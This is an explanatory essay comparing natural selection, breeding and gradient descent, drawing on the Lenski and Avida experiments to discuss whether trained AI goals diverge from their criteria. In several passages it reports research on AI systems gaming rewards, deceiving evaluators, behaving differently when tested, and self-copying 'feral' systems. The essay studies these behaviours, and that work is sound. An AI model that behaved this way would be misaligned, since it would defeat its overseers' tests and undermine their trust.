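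Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the foxes back to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs taken there in the 1920s, decades before Belyaev started, show tame foxes with white patches. Lord and colleagues also doubt that domestic animals share a consistent syndrome.

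The foxes' history shows that the experiment didn't create these traits from wild foxes. Selecting for tameness may still have made the traits more common, since selection usually works on variation that already exists. Trut's figures allow a rough check. Curled tails appeared in about 9,400 of every 100,000 tame foxes, compared with 830 of every 100,000 unselected ones. Floppy ears, which popular accounts often mention, differed little, at 230 compared with 170. Even the difference in tails may not be due to selection, because a rare trait can become common by chance in a population descended from a few parents.

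The change in the foxes' behaviour is much better established than the changes in their appearance. The foxes are weaker evidence about unpredictable side effects than the livestock, because nobody had measured beforehand how tameness varied with coat or tail, so there was no forecast to test.

### Whether AI systems are themselves under selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection applies literally to AI systems, rather than as an analogy for training. The systems vary, people copy some more than others, and the copies keep many of the originals' features. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to favour selfish AI systems. For instance, a company whose AI has the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" may outcompete one whose AI never breaks the law.

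Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions for selection, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek. Selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody controls who reproduces. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, the result depends on what those people want. Market competition doesn't have to make products more dangerous either; airlines, for example, have become safer. But they warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also share Hendrycks's fear of systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision.

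*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a case between the two, in which AI programs design their successors while people decide how much computing power each program gets. That share is the program's fitness. Average fitness can fall indefinitely, because a program may design worse successors. But it approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself.

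If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness independently of ability, the population maximises both deception and ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, although programs could still learn to exploit those. The model doesn't include communication between programs or any response to what people do, so it can't be used to predict whether people would notice the deception and change course, as dairy breeders eventually did with fertility.

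## Evolution rerun in flasks and in computers

Each breed of farm animal has only one history, and a single history can't show whether its outcome was likely or a fluke. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if we could replay the tape of life from an early point. He expected a different result each time. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* quotes his reason, which is that every outcome depends on "an unpredictable sequence of antecedent states". Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, disagreed. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, he thinks that evolution can take many routes but has few destinations, because different species often arrive at the same adaptations, which biologists call convergence. One of his examples in *Evolution*,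 his 2010 case for predictability, is the rotating motor that many microbes use to swim. It evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

Biologists can start many identical populations of microbes or computer programs and compare how they evolve, though nobody can replay the history of life.

### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical cells. He wanted to know whether evolution repeats itself, given that selection is powerful but mutations are random (Mauger 2025, *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*).

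Each population lives in a flask of liquid with a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of the population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations. The populations never mix, and the bacteria reproduce without sex, so each population relies on its own mutations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. They can later revive the frozen bacteria to compete against their descendants or to restart evolution from that point.

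The experiment is still running. Lenski's former colleague Jeffrey Barrick took it over in Texas in 2022 and brought it back to Michigan State University in 2025. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025) report that the populations passed 80,000 generations in August 2024, restarted in Michigan at 82,000 on 10 September 2025, and had reached 82,500 by late November. At 25 years per generation, that many human generations would take about two million years.

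### Forecasting average fitness

To measure fitness, researchers mix bacteria from an evolved population with a reference strain and let the two compete for the same glucose. One type forms red colonies on a test plate and the other forms white ones, so the researchers can count both before and after the competition. Relative fitness, *w*, is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the reference strain's. If *w* is 1.5, the evolved bacteria double three times in the time the reference strain doubles twice.

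Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves that both slow down in this way. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the versions that best fit the first 50,000 generations, where *t* is the number of generations:

Hyperbola: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)

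Power law: *w* = (1 + 0.00515*t*)⁰·⁰⁹⁵

The hyperbola never rises above 1.70, while the power law has no upper limit but eventually rises very slowly. Once *t* is large, fitness under the power law rises by about 24% each time *t* grows tenfold.

| Generation | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
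| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart over the first 20,000 generations but diverge later. When the researchers fitted both to only the data from those generations, the power law accurately predicted fitness up to generation 50,000, while the other curve's predictions were consistently too low (The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *What We've Learned about Evolution from the LTEE*).

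A fairer test was to forecast fitness in generations that nobody had yet measured. Lenski and his colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations to see how much fitness increased between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The hyperbola fitted in 2013 predicted a gain of 1.3%, and the power law predicted 3.9%. They measured a gain of 5.1%. The power law's forecast was much closer, though still somewhat low, by a margin that chance could only just explain.

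Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski also proposed an explanation for the curve. Bacteria with different useful mutations compete, so many useful mutations are lost, and a mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already well adapted. A model with these two features produces a power law. It also predicted that populations with much higher mutation rates would improve faster, and they did.

However, the curve alone is weak evidence for this explanation. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve barely distinguishes between competing models, including some in which mutations don't affect one another's value. A forecast can therefore be accurate even if the forecaster is wrong about what is happening in the cells.

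The forecast also covers only success in competition. When each grows alone in a flask, the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor, partly because their cells are larger. *The stagnation paradox* points out that people often misread the rise in fitness as meaning that evolved bacteria do better than their ancestors even when grown alone. Biologists have several ways to calculate fitness from a competition, and Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, warn that the common ones give different results and can lead to different conclusions.

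### The same genes but different mutations

The populations also changed in similar ways. Their cells grew larger, the coiling of their DNA changed, and they began growing soon after each transfer instead of waiting about an hour as the ancestor had.

Many of the genetic changes were parallel too. *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues, 2016) analysed 264 complete genomes from the twelve populations. In populations that kept the original mutation rate, about half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 57 genes, which make up only about 2% of the DNA that codes for proteins. A biologist who had seen the genomes from a few populations could therefore have made good guesses about which genes would change in the others.

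She could seldom have guessed the exact mutation. Lenski and his colleagues found that even when most or all of the populations had a useful mutation in the same gene, very few of these mutations were identical.

The populations also differed in how fit they became. Among the nine in the 2015 study, fitness had a standard deviation of about 5%, which is small beside a total gain of about 70% but too large to be measurement error. One population had the lowest fitness at every point tested. It also improved less than any of the others, even though mutations usually help more in less fit bacteria, which should have let it catch up. Lenski and his colleagues suspect that disruptive mutations had left it with fewer ways to improve, though they call this conjecture.

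Some changes spread without being useful. In 2024 the lab's manager, Alexa Morton, noticed that a population which had always formed white colonies was turning red. At generation 80,000 she found one red colony among about a hundred white ones, and by generation 80,767 every colony on the plate was red. She suspected that bacteria from another flask had contaminated the population. But DNA sequencing showed that the population had exactly reversed the single mutation that distinguished its ancestor from the red strain, which nobody had seen in more than 30 years of the experiment. The mutation makes no difference to fitness in the flasks, and probably spread because it happened to arise in bacteria that also had a useful mutation.

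### The population that fed on citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. The liquid has far more citrate than glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. In 2003, after more than 31,000 generations, one flask became unusually cloudy because bacteria in it had evolved to feed on the citrate and had multiplied.

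There were two plausible explanations for the delay. The necessary mutation might be very rare, in which case any of the populations could have had it at any time. Or it might work only in bacteria that already had certain other mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by restarting evolution from frozen samples of the same population. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral type, or among 9 trillion cells from samples frozen in the first 15,000 generations. Samples from generation 20,000 onwards did produce some, though rarely. By then, the population must have acquired at least one mutation that made citrate use more likely to evolve.

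In 2012 Blount and colleagues identified that later step. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally off when oxygen is present. A copying error had duplicated the gene and placed the new copy beside a genetic switch that works in oxygen. The first bacteria with this change fed on citrate poorly, and later mutations improved the ability.

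This resembles what Gould had in mind, but it combines two meanings of contingency. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out that the word can mean an event that is unlikely, or an event that depends on an earlier one. The evolution of citrate feeding was both. But when *E. coli* went without fresh food for long periods, separate populations acquired many of the same mutations, even though some of these were useful only after others. An outcome that depends on earlier events may therefore still be predictable if those events tend to recur.

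The chance of citrate users appearing also depended on the conditions. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report that only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability after 30 years. They argue that a population had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition from other useful mutations died down. In 2016, however, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues at the University of Idaho repeatedly obtained citrate users within about 100 generations by growing *E. coli* where citrate was the main food left. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* describes the argument that followed as mostly about semantics, such as what counts as "new genetic information". The difference in conditions matters more for forecasting evolution, because it made a trait that had taken one population 15 years to evolve almost routine.

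### Forecasting a total and forecasting a trait

A biologist in 1988 could have suspected that *E. coli* might evolve to use citrate, because the flasks contained plenty of it and another researcher had described a single citrate-using mutant in 1982. But she couldn't have known which population would do it, or when. Even now, one success in twelve populations is a poor basis for a forecast. A thirteenth population run for the same length of time would have an estimated chance of about 8% of evolving the ability, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 38%.

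Once one population evolved to use citrate, Wiser and his colleagues had to leave it out of their power-law analysis, because the usual competitions no longer measured its fitness properly. The 2015 test left it out as well. The power law therefore describes how populations improve on glucose, and it made no prediction about the evolution of citrate use, the most dramatic event in the experiment.

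Average fitness is easier to forecast because many different mutations can raise it. If one useful mutation fails to appear or is lost, another can raise fitness by a similar amount, and averaging over several populations further reduces the effect of chance. Citrate use had no such substitutes. It needed an unusual rearrangement of DNA in bacteria that earlier mutations had prepared. Traits such as larger cells, which appeared in every flask, are predictable for the same reason as average fitness. So Conway Morris may be right about traits that can evolve in many ways, and Gould about those that can evolve in only a few.

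*Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* describes an earlier experiment in which yeast made slowing but predictable gains over 4,000 generations, much as *E. coli* did. The average performance of AI models may also follow a smooth trend without making it possible to predict when a particular ability will appear.

### Digital organisms and the hardest function

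Computers can repeat evolution many more times. In the program Avida, each digital organism is a short list of instructions that copies itself, sometimes with random errors. Organisms compete for space and processing time, so those that copy themselves faster tend to spread. Wiser (2015) found that their average fitness follows the same kind of power law as the fitness of the *E. coli*, in both the simplest and the most complex environments he tried. He suggests this may be a general feature of evolving systems.

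Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida to study a particular trait in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). They gave organisms extra processing time for performing any of nine logical operations on numbers, with more for harder operations. The hardest, "equals", compares two binary numbers digit by digit and marks where they match. The researchers started 50 populations from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the operations.

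Equals evolved in 23 of the 50 populations (46%), which is a much better basis for a forecast than one flask in twelve. A new run under the same conditions would probably have between a third and a three-fifths chance of success, but nobody could say in advance whether it would succeed.

The researchers then rewarded only equals and not the eight easier operations. None of 50 populations evolved it. Equals had previously evolved from parts that first spread because they performed simpler operations, and without rewards for those operations, selection no longer favored those parts.

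In the Idaho experiment, by contrast, selecting directly for citrate use worked well. The bacteria needed only a few changes because they already had the transporter gene and the machinery to digest citrate, whereas the digital ancestor was many steps away from equals. To predict whether a process will produce a trait, we therefore need to know what the population can already do, whether the process rewards the trait, and which intermediate steps it rewards.

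Even with the right rewards, a lineage could get worse just before it succeeded. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, 111 mutational steps led from the ancestor to the first organism that performed equals. Of these, 45 were beneficial when they occurred, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. One of the most harmful came immediately before equals appeared and more than halved the organism's fitness. But when the researchers reversed that mutation in the descendant, the descendant lost the ability to perform equals.

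### Criteria met in unintended ways

In Avida, the researchers knew exactly what they were rewarding and could check that organisms had done it. Other experiments have gone less smoothly. Joel Lehman and dozens of colleagues collected such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018, published in a journal in 2020), many of them from the people who ran the experiments.

One researcher tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, but twice got creatures that scored well without jumping. He first scored each creature by how high its centre of gravity rose, and evolution produced tall towers that stood still. He then scored creatures by how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground, and evolution produced tall creatures that toppled over and swung that block into the air in a somersault.

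In another case, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a program for sorting lists. The test checked only whether the items in the program's output were in order. The evolved version always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no items out of order. The test didn't require the output to contain the original items, which was so obvious that nobody had thought to write it down. Some current AI models exploit flaws in their rewards in a similar way.

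The third case shows that testing for a problem can itself become a selection pressure. Ofria wanted to study Avida populations in which mutations never made organisms copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying speeds in the main population began to rise again. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's inputs, so the test no longer caught the fast ones. Ofria changed the test inputs to resemble those in the main population. Organisms then evolved to use their speed-enhancing functions at random only some of the time, and some of them passed the test.

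Those organisms did not know that anyone was testing them. The test deleted those that copied themselves quickly everywhere and kept any that happened to copy slowly during the test. In the same way, a breeder who culls the hens she sees fighting would favour hens that fight only when she is away.

Evolution can also do exactly what the researcher wanted by means that nobody would have designed. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using a physical chip that software can rewire. Engineers would normally use a clock to time the signal, but Thompson provided none and let evolution use only 100 of the chip's cells. He tested 50 designs in each generation, kept and recombined the better ones, and after several thousand generations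 had a circuit that did the job almost perfectly.

To find which cells mattered, he held the output of one cell after another constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only about a third of the cells mattered. A few of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked worse without them. They presumably influenced their neighbours through physical effects that designers try to avoid, such as interference or tiny changes in the power supply.

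The circuit had evolved on one part of a chip and worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part. It was reliable over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range in the laboratory while it was evolving. The selection criterion had not required it to work under other conditions. Thompson could have predicted that the circuit might depend on its surroundings, since he had deliberately allowed designs that relied on the chip's physics, but he couldn't have drawn the circuit in advance. Evolving it on several chips at different temperatures would have favoured designs that worked across those conditions.

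Most of the problems in the collection were fairly easy to correct once someone noticed them. A researcher who sees a creature somersault can change the score and start again, though the jumping case and Ofria's tests show that the first correction may not be enough. Such corrections also help explain why these stories rarely appeared in print. Lehman and his colleagues write that researchers fix the bug or change the experiment, and that a one-off surprise ends up as a single data point. Before the collection, mostly people in the field had heard of these cases.

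Unreported cases suggest that surprises are more common than the published record implies. But the collection can't show how common they are, because the people who compiled it were looking for surprises and had no reason to include runs in which nothing odd happened. Thirty surprises could come from a few hundred experiments or from a few million. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as an unintended solution, run the same experiment many times, and report every run, as the Avida team did when it counted the populations that evolved the equals function.

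## How natural selection and gradient descent differ

The bacteria in Lenski's flasks and the digital organisms in Avida changed through random mutation. Most mutations had no effect or were harmful, and the few useful ones spread. Gradient descent calculates which changes to a model would improve it before making them. This is the most obvious difference between evolution and AI training, but other differences matter more for the goals a trained system ends up with.

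### One update of each process

Natural selection acts on genetic differences. Squirrels in the same generation differ because each parent passes on a reshuffled half of its genes and a few new mutations. A training step for a language model doesn't need this variety. It usually adjusts a single network, using gradient descent to calculate the changes from the network's errors.

Natural selection among squirrels depends on how many young each one leaves compared with the others. A squirrel that raises four pups has an advantage if its neighbours raise three and a disadvantage if they raise five. By contrast, a language model's loss on a piece of text does not depend on how well other models do.

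Natural selection and gradient descent also receive very different amounts of information. If only one of two equally promising animals has offspring, the result provides one bit about which genes are better, and if only one of 1,024 does, it provides ten. Sexual reproduction increases the amount, because selection can then act on different genes in different animals, but each animal's life still yields only one count of offspring, which depends heavily on luck.

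A language model gets feedback on every word during training. If it gave the right word a probability of 25%, that word carries two bits of information the model had not predicted, and a million such words carry two million bits. Much of this is accidental detail that will never recur, but gradient descent still receives far more information than natural selection does.

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, is closer to natural selection in how little information its feedback can carry. When a model writes a thousand words of reasoning and a checker marks only the final answer right or wrong, the mark supplies at most one bit of information. Gradient descent can still use that bit to make each of the thousand words more or less likely next time.

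Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in what they carry forward. A young squirrel inherits its mother's genes but not her knowledge of where the nuts are, so its brain has to start learning afresh. Gradient descent adjusts the same network at every step, so what the network has learned carries over to the next one.

### When random mutation follows the gradient

Under some conditions, blind mutation amounts to a noisy form of gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a single network. Their procedure adds a small random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. If the loss does not rise, the network keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, the network keeps it with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*), where a larger *β* means stricter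 selection. For very small mutations, the average change in a parameter at each step is

−(*βσ*²/2) × (slope of the loss)

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2.

A network with one parameter shows why. Suppose the loss rises with the parameter, with slope *g*. If the network kept every mutation, the upward and downward ones would cancel out. Instead, it keeps every downward mutation but rejects an upward one of size *ε* with a probability of about *βgε*. Half the mutations are upward and the average of *ε*² is *σ*², so the rejections leave an average shift of −*βgσ*²/2.

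Individual steps vary widely around the average. The toy loss (*w* − 3)² has a slope of −6 at *w* = 0. With *σ* = 0.01 and *β* = 1, the parameter moves an average of 0.0003 towards the minimum at each step, while a typical mutation is about 0.01 in either direction. It takes about a thousand steps for the steady drift to outweigh the accumulated random movement.

Mutation is also much slower when there are many parameters. Keeping only the mutations that do not raise the loss moves the network downhill by about 0.4*σ* per attempt, however steep the slope. In a network with a million parameters, a typical mutation has a total length of about 1,000*σ*, nearly all of it sideways. A gradient step of that length would go straight downhill, about 2,500 times as far as mutation gets per attempt, provided the slope stayed the same over that distance.

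The proof holds for a network of any design, but it does not extend to populations of networks that communicate or to mutations that change a network's wiring. Whitelam and colleagues also observed the correspondence in simulations with mutations of ordinary size. They compare their result to the proof that a large enough network can represent any smooth function, which shows what networks can do but not how to use them to solve a particular problem.

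Similar reasoning applies to a simple model of reproduction in which a parent splits into a perfect copy and a mutant, and one of the two, more often the fitter, takes the parent's place. In this model, the genome is a list of continuous numbers, fitness depends on it in a fixed way, and mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. On average, the next mutant to take over differs from its parent in the direction in which fitness rises fastest, because sideways mutations cancel out. The result also holds for larger populations that mix their genes, as long as every mutation eventually spreads to the whole population or disappears, and no mutation changes another's effect on fitness.

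Real organisms break most of these assumptions. Genes often affect each other's value, so recombination can break up combinations that worked well. Fitness also depends on the rest of the population. A long train helps a peacock only if peahens like it, and their preference evolves along with the train. The train, the best-known example of an unforeseen trait, therefore comes from a kind of selection that the equivalence does not cover. The model also leaves out learning within a lifetime, which is how people acquire most of what they know.

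The match with AI training is loose as well. In ordinary training, the noise comes from the random choice of examples. If every example that pushes one parameter up also pushes another up, the two move together at each step, even if the pushes average to zero. If the changes came from mutations that were equally likely in every direction, the two parameters would change independently.

The equivalence is also less surprising than it sounds. When mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any procedure that favours improvements will follow the slope on average. Two such procedures can still find different kinds of solutions, as even two standard varieties of gradient descent can.

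The breeder's equation may be a more useful link, because networks have a counterpart to genetic covariances. When two behaviours depend on the same parameters, training that changes one will usually change the other, even if the loss doesn't measure it.

### The genome as a bottleneck

Many critics think it matters more that selection and training act on different things. Selection changes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns, while training changes the network that does the thinking. Steven Byrnes makes this point in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) He notes that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. A 750-megabyte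 genome would have about one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

Byrnes later added that counting synapses overstates how much a brain stores, since 100 trillion of them in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks, even on very conservative assumptions, that people must learn almost everything they know.

Training has no bottleneck like the genome. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and gradient descent can adjust every one of them. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, more than 400 times as much as the human genome.

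Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that programmers write to train a model, with the programmers in the place of evolution. A person's lifetime of learning then corresponds to the training run, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained model. He notes that people have designed every widely used learning algorithm, and he expects them to design AGI's too. An automated search would gather too little information to design a slow learner from nothing if it had to run the learner from start to finish before each adjustment.

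A commenter on the post objected that a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues had used evolutionary search to rediscover a known learning method. Byrnes replied that the search had filled one gap in probably thousands of lines of human-written code, and that by his calculation its answer contained at most 104 bits. The researchers had also made sure that the known method was among the possible answers.

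Another commenter's objection is harder to answer. GPT-3 can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, using a procedure that gradient descent found and no programmer wrote, much as evolution found the brain's learning procedure. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 learns this way to some extent, but he doubts that a model could keep expanding its knowledge indefinitely without further training. The genome bottleneck is therefore a real difference between evolution and training, but the analogy becomes closer as models do more of their learning while in use.

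The bottleneck also affects which goals a system can acquire. As Hubinger and colleagues pointed out, early humans could not sense DNA, so to make them care about their genes, the genome would have had to include a description of genes and of what helps to spread them. Wanting food or avoiding pain takes a much shorter description, because humans can sense food and pain. A language model, by contrast, can learn the idea of honesty from its training text.

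Removing the bottleneck does not remove proxies, though. As the sucralose example showed, finer control over the brain would not have helped selection to favour a distinction that no ancestor faced. But the proxies may be different, because a small genome favours crude ones, such as a liking for sweetness, while a large network has room for detailed ones. A detailed proxy might match the developers' intention much more closely, but it might also be much harder to describe or notice.

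### Learning within a lifetime

CuriousApe11 (2023), in the LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, suggests comparing gradient descent to the brain's learning rules. Barnett and his colleagues prefer much the same comparison. If a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to a training run, we should ask how people's values relate to what their brains find rewarding.

Comparing gradient descent to human learning within a lifetime has some advantages over comparing it to natural selection. Brains and neural networks both learn by adjusting a huge number of connections in response to experience. Researchers can study children today, but they can't go back and measure selection in the Pleistocene. They also have billions of people with different upbringings to compare, whereas the human species evolved only once.

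The comparison still shows goals diverging from the criterion. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless bliss but killed a member of their family, even though pressing it would bring them far more reward than anything else they could do. They care about the people and things they have found rewarding, not about reward itself. But this kind of divergence is fairly easy to foresee, and mostly welcome. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them, even if she becomes very powerful.

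One weakness of this argument is that the brain's reward system already works, because evolution tuned it over millions of years. People's strongest attachments depend on social instincts that nobody yet knows how to write into an AI. A snake as intelligent as a human that grew up in a human family and went to school would probably come to value very different things from its classmates, because it would find different things rewarding. Human childhoods are therefore good evidence about how the human reward system works across many different upbringings, but much weaker evidence about the new rewards that developers invent.

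Byrnes raises another problem in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, his 2025 review of the debate. Individuals often resist easy rewards. Byrnes, for example, has no wish to take cocaine. But over the generations, people have invented ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl, each of which stimulates an innate drive more directly than what came before. For a whole society over a long enough time, the lifetime comparison begins to look more like the one with sucralose.

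People also disagree about how much of a mind comes from learning. Answering CuriousApe11's question, Byrnes says he gives learning within a lifetime a larger role than Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker do. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view, and that this explains some of the pair's disagreements with people like him. If much of the adult mind is innate, selection shaped it more directly, and the original comparison is stronger. In another answer, Charlie Steiner points out that evolution may be the better analogy for future systems that do a lot of learning how to learn.

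The brain has been a better guide than evolution to the technical details of AI. It helped inspire convolutional networks, which recognise images, and experience replay, in which a system relearns from stored memories. People mostly noticed the parallels with evolution afterwards. For example, a network trained on a second task often loses its skill at the first, much as a species in a new environment often loses structures it no longer uses. Still, a comparison that helps people design networks may not help them predict what goals those networks will have.

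### What developers can do

Unlike evolution, developers can choose the training data, inspect the result and train again. This is a main reason *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding.

Byrnes tries to keep the lesson of evolution while adding a designer. He imagines a demigod called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago to be good at passing on their genes. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, each for a sensible reason, such as pain to keep them from getting injured and a liking for sweet things so that they would eat sugary food. She tested groups of them in Africa, made some adjustments, and left them alone until 2025.

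On her return, Ev would find that people still have the drives she gave them, such as liking sweet food and sex. But they also take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them, care deeply about where Jupiter is in the sky, and explore imaginary landscapes without leaving the house. Byrnes doesn't say whether she would be pleased, since readers can give a fictional character whatever aims they like. He thinks she would certainly be surprised, and that AI systems might surprise their developers in the same way.

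One objection is that Ev was careless, whereas real developers can foresee some of these problems, test a model before release and supervise it afterwards. Byrnes takes the point about supervision seriously, because Ev was absent for the whole 100,000 years. He is less impressed by testing, because an AI that goes on learning will come up with ideas and options that did not exist when the developers tested it. Even after watching people all his life and with his own thoughts to examine, he remains radically uncertain about what humanity will be like in the distant future.

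Optimists reply that a model's values may carry over to new situations more easily than its abilities do. For example, most people know they don't want a super-plague, even though they don't know how to make one. A model could learn such preferences long before it learned the skills, and could ask a person whenever it was unsure. Byrnes agrees that this would work if the model were firmly motivated to do what people want, but doubts that the motivation would survive repeated changes in how the model understands the world.

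The characters in *The Standard Analogy* disagree about how much developers' control achieves. Simplicia, the optimist, says selection surprises people who have not thought carefully about what they are selecting for. Her opponent, Doomimir, mentions insects that researchers bred for small populations, which took to eating larvae instead of breeding less. Simplicia thinks a careful experimenter can learn to anticipate such results. Doomimir says it is no surprise that today's models seem to work well, because developers have trained them to seem good to people.

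Developers' control therefore depends on their ability to detect the problem. They can train against a side effect that shows up in tests, which evolution never could. But more rounds of testing and retraining won't remove one that the tests miss, and may favour models that misbehave only outside the tests, as happened with Ofria's digital organisms.

### Starting from human text

Language models learn to predict human text before developers train them with rewards. Simplicia thinks the simplest program that predicts this text well probably just predicts the next word, and she sees no reason to expect a schemer that would prefer easily predicted text. The later training with rewards then needs to add less, because the model can already imitate the steps people take to solve problems.

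Developers often restrict that later training as well, by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's outputs become less like those of the original text predictor. They usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a trained model always gives an answer that the original gave once in a thousand tries, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the original gave it once in a trillion tries, the divergence is about 27.6. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the first answer lowers the reward by 0.69 points and the second by 2.76, so training favors a very unusual answer only if its reward before the penalty is much higher.

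Language models learn to imitate text that people wrote, whereas early humans did not evolve by imitating a stock of recorded behaviour. Some of a language model's traits should be much easier to foresee than those of an evolved species, because they are traits of the people who wrote the text.

But people also write about lying, flattery and revenge, so an output can be ordinary for a human and still not be what the developers wanted. The penalty limits how unusual the model's words are, whatever its reasons for producing them. The argument also gets weaker as rewards account for more of the training. Simplicia is reassured by "a little bit" of reinforcement learning on top of a model that mostly imitates people, but she says she would be terrified of a brute-force search for whatever program got the most reward.

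### Whether evolution had a target

Some critics object that evolution isn't trying to achieve anything, but a loss function isn't either. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a LessWrong post, accepts that one can imagine evolution as having a goal but criticizes the inference from humans to AI on other grounds.

Its best objection is that evolution's failure to make people care about genetic fitness may show only that this goal is hard to specify through a genome, and AI developers don't work through one. A genome is a recipe for building people, and perhaps no recipe could guarantee that every adult, however they grew up, would care about something so abstract, even if particular brains could.

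The post also argues that the comparison is out of date, because researchers can now study how trained models behave in unfamiliar conditions, and even poor evidence of this kind is more informative than a broad analogy. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about a coming war might estimate its casualties from the average of all past wars, but that average is of little use once she knows who is fighting. The post does accept the weakest version of the argument, that a process selecting for one thing can produce a system that wants another.

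One commenter said the argument had always been that you can't tell from a low loss how a system achieved it, and so can't tell what the system will do in new conditions. The commenter saw evolution as one piece of evidence for this, not as the argument itself.

The lack of a target makes it hard to say what counts as a failure. Doomimir expects that people who could copy their minds into computers would give up DNA, and sees this as a break with what evolution selected for. According to the 2026 post, selection favours the spread of traits, whatever carries them. Organisms seldom make spare copies of their DNA, although doing so would take very few resources. By that standard, people who passed on their traits in digital form would not have failed.

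Simplicia uses the same freedom to reach the opposite conclusion from Doomimir's. A farmer says that he breeds cows for milk, not for fitness, although only the cows he breeds from leave calves. If we describe nature in the same way, selection trained humans to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and they turned out to want sex, food, friends and health, which looks like getting what you train for. Her description is as accurate as Doomimir's, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what people would do once they could have sex without children.

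A developer can keep a loss fixed for a whole training run, but what counts as fit changes with the climate, rivals and the tastes of mates, so a population may be adapting to conditions that are already disappearing. To that extent, a trained model should match its criterion more closely than a species does, but only while the criterion stays fixed. The criterion may change during training if it depends on the judgement of people or other models.

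### What outward performance leaves open

Defenders of the comparison can accept most of these differences, because their case depends on one similarity: both processes shape a system according to what it does. In a passage Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky uses this similarity to explain why an AI's abilities should carry over to new situations better than its goals. He argues that a false belief causes mistakes wherever it matters, and training corrects them. A goal that fits the training cases but would go wrong elsewhere causes no mistakes in training, so training has nothing to correct. He expects this of both natural selection and gradient descent.

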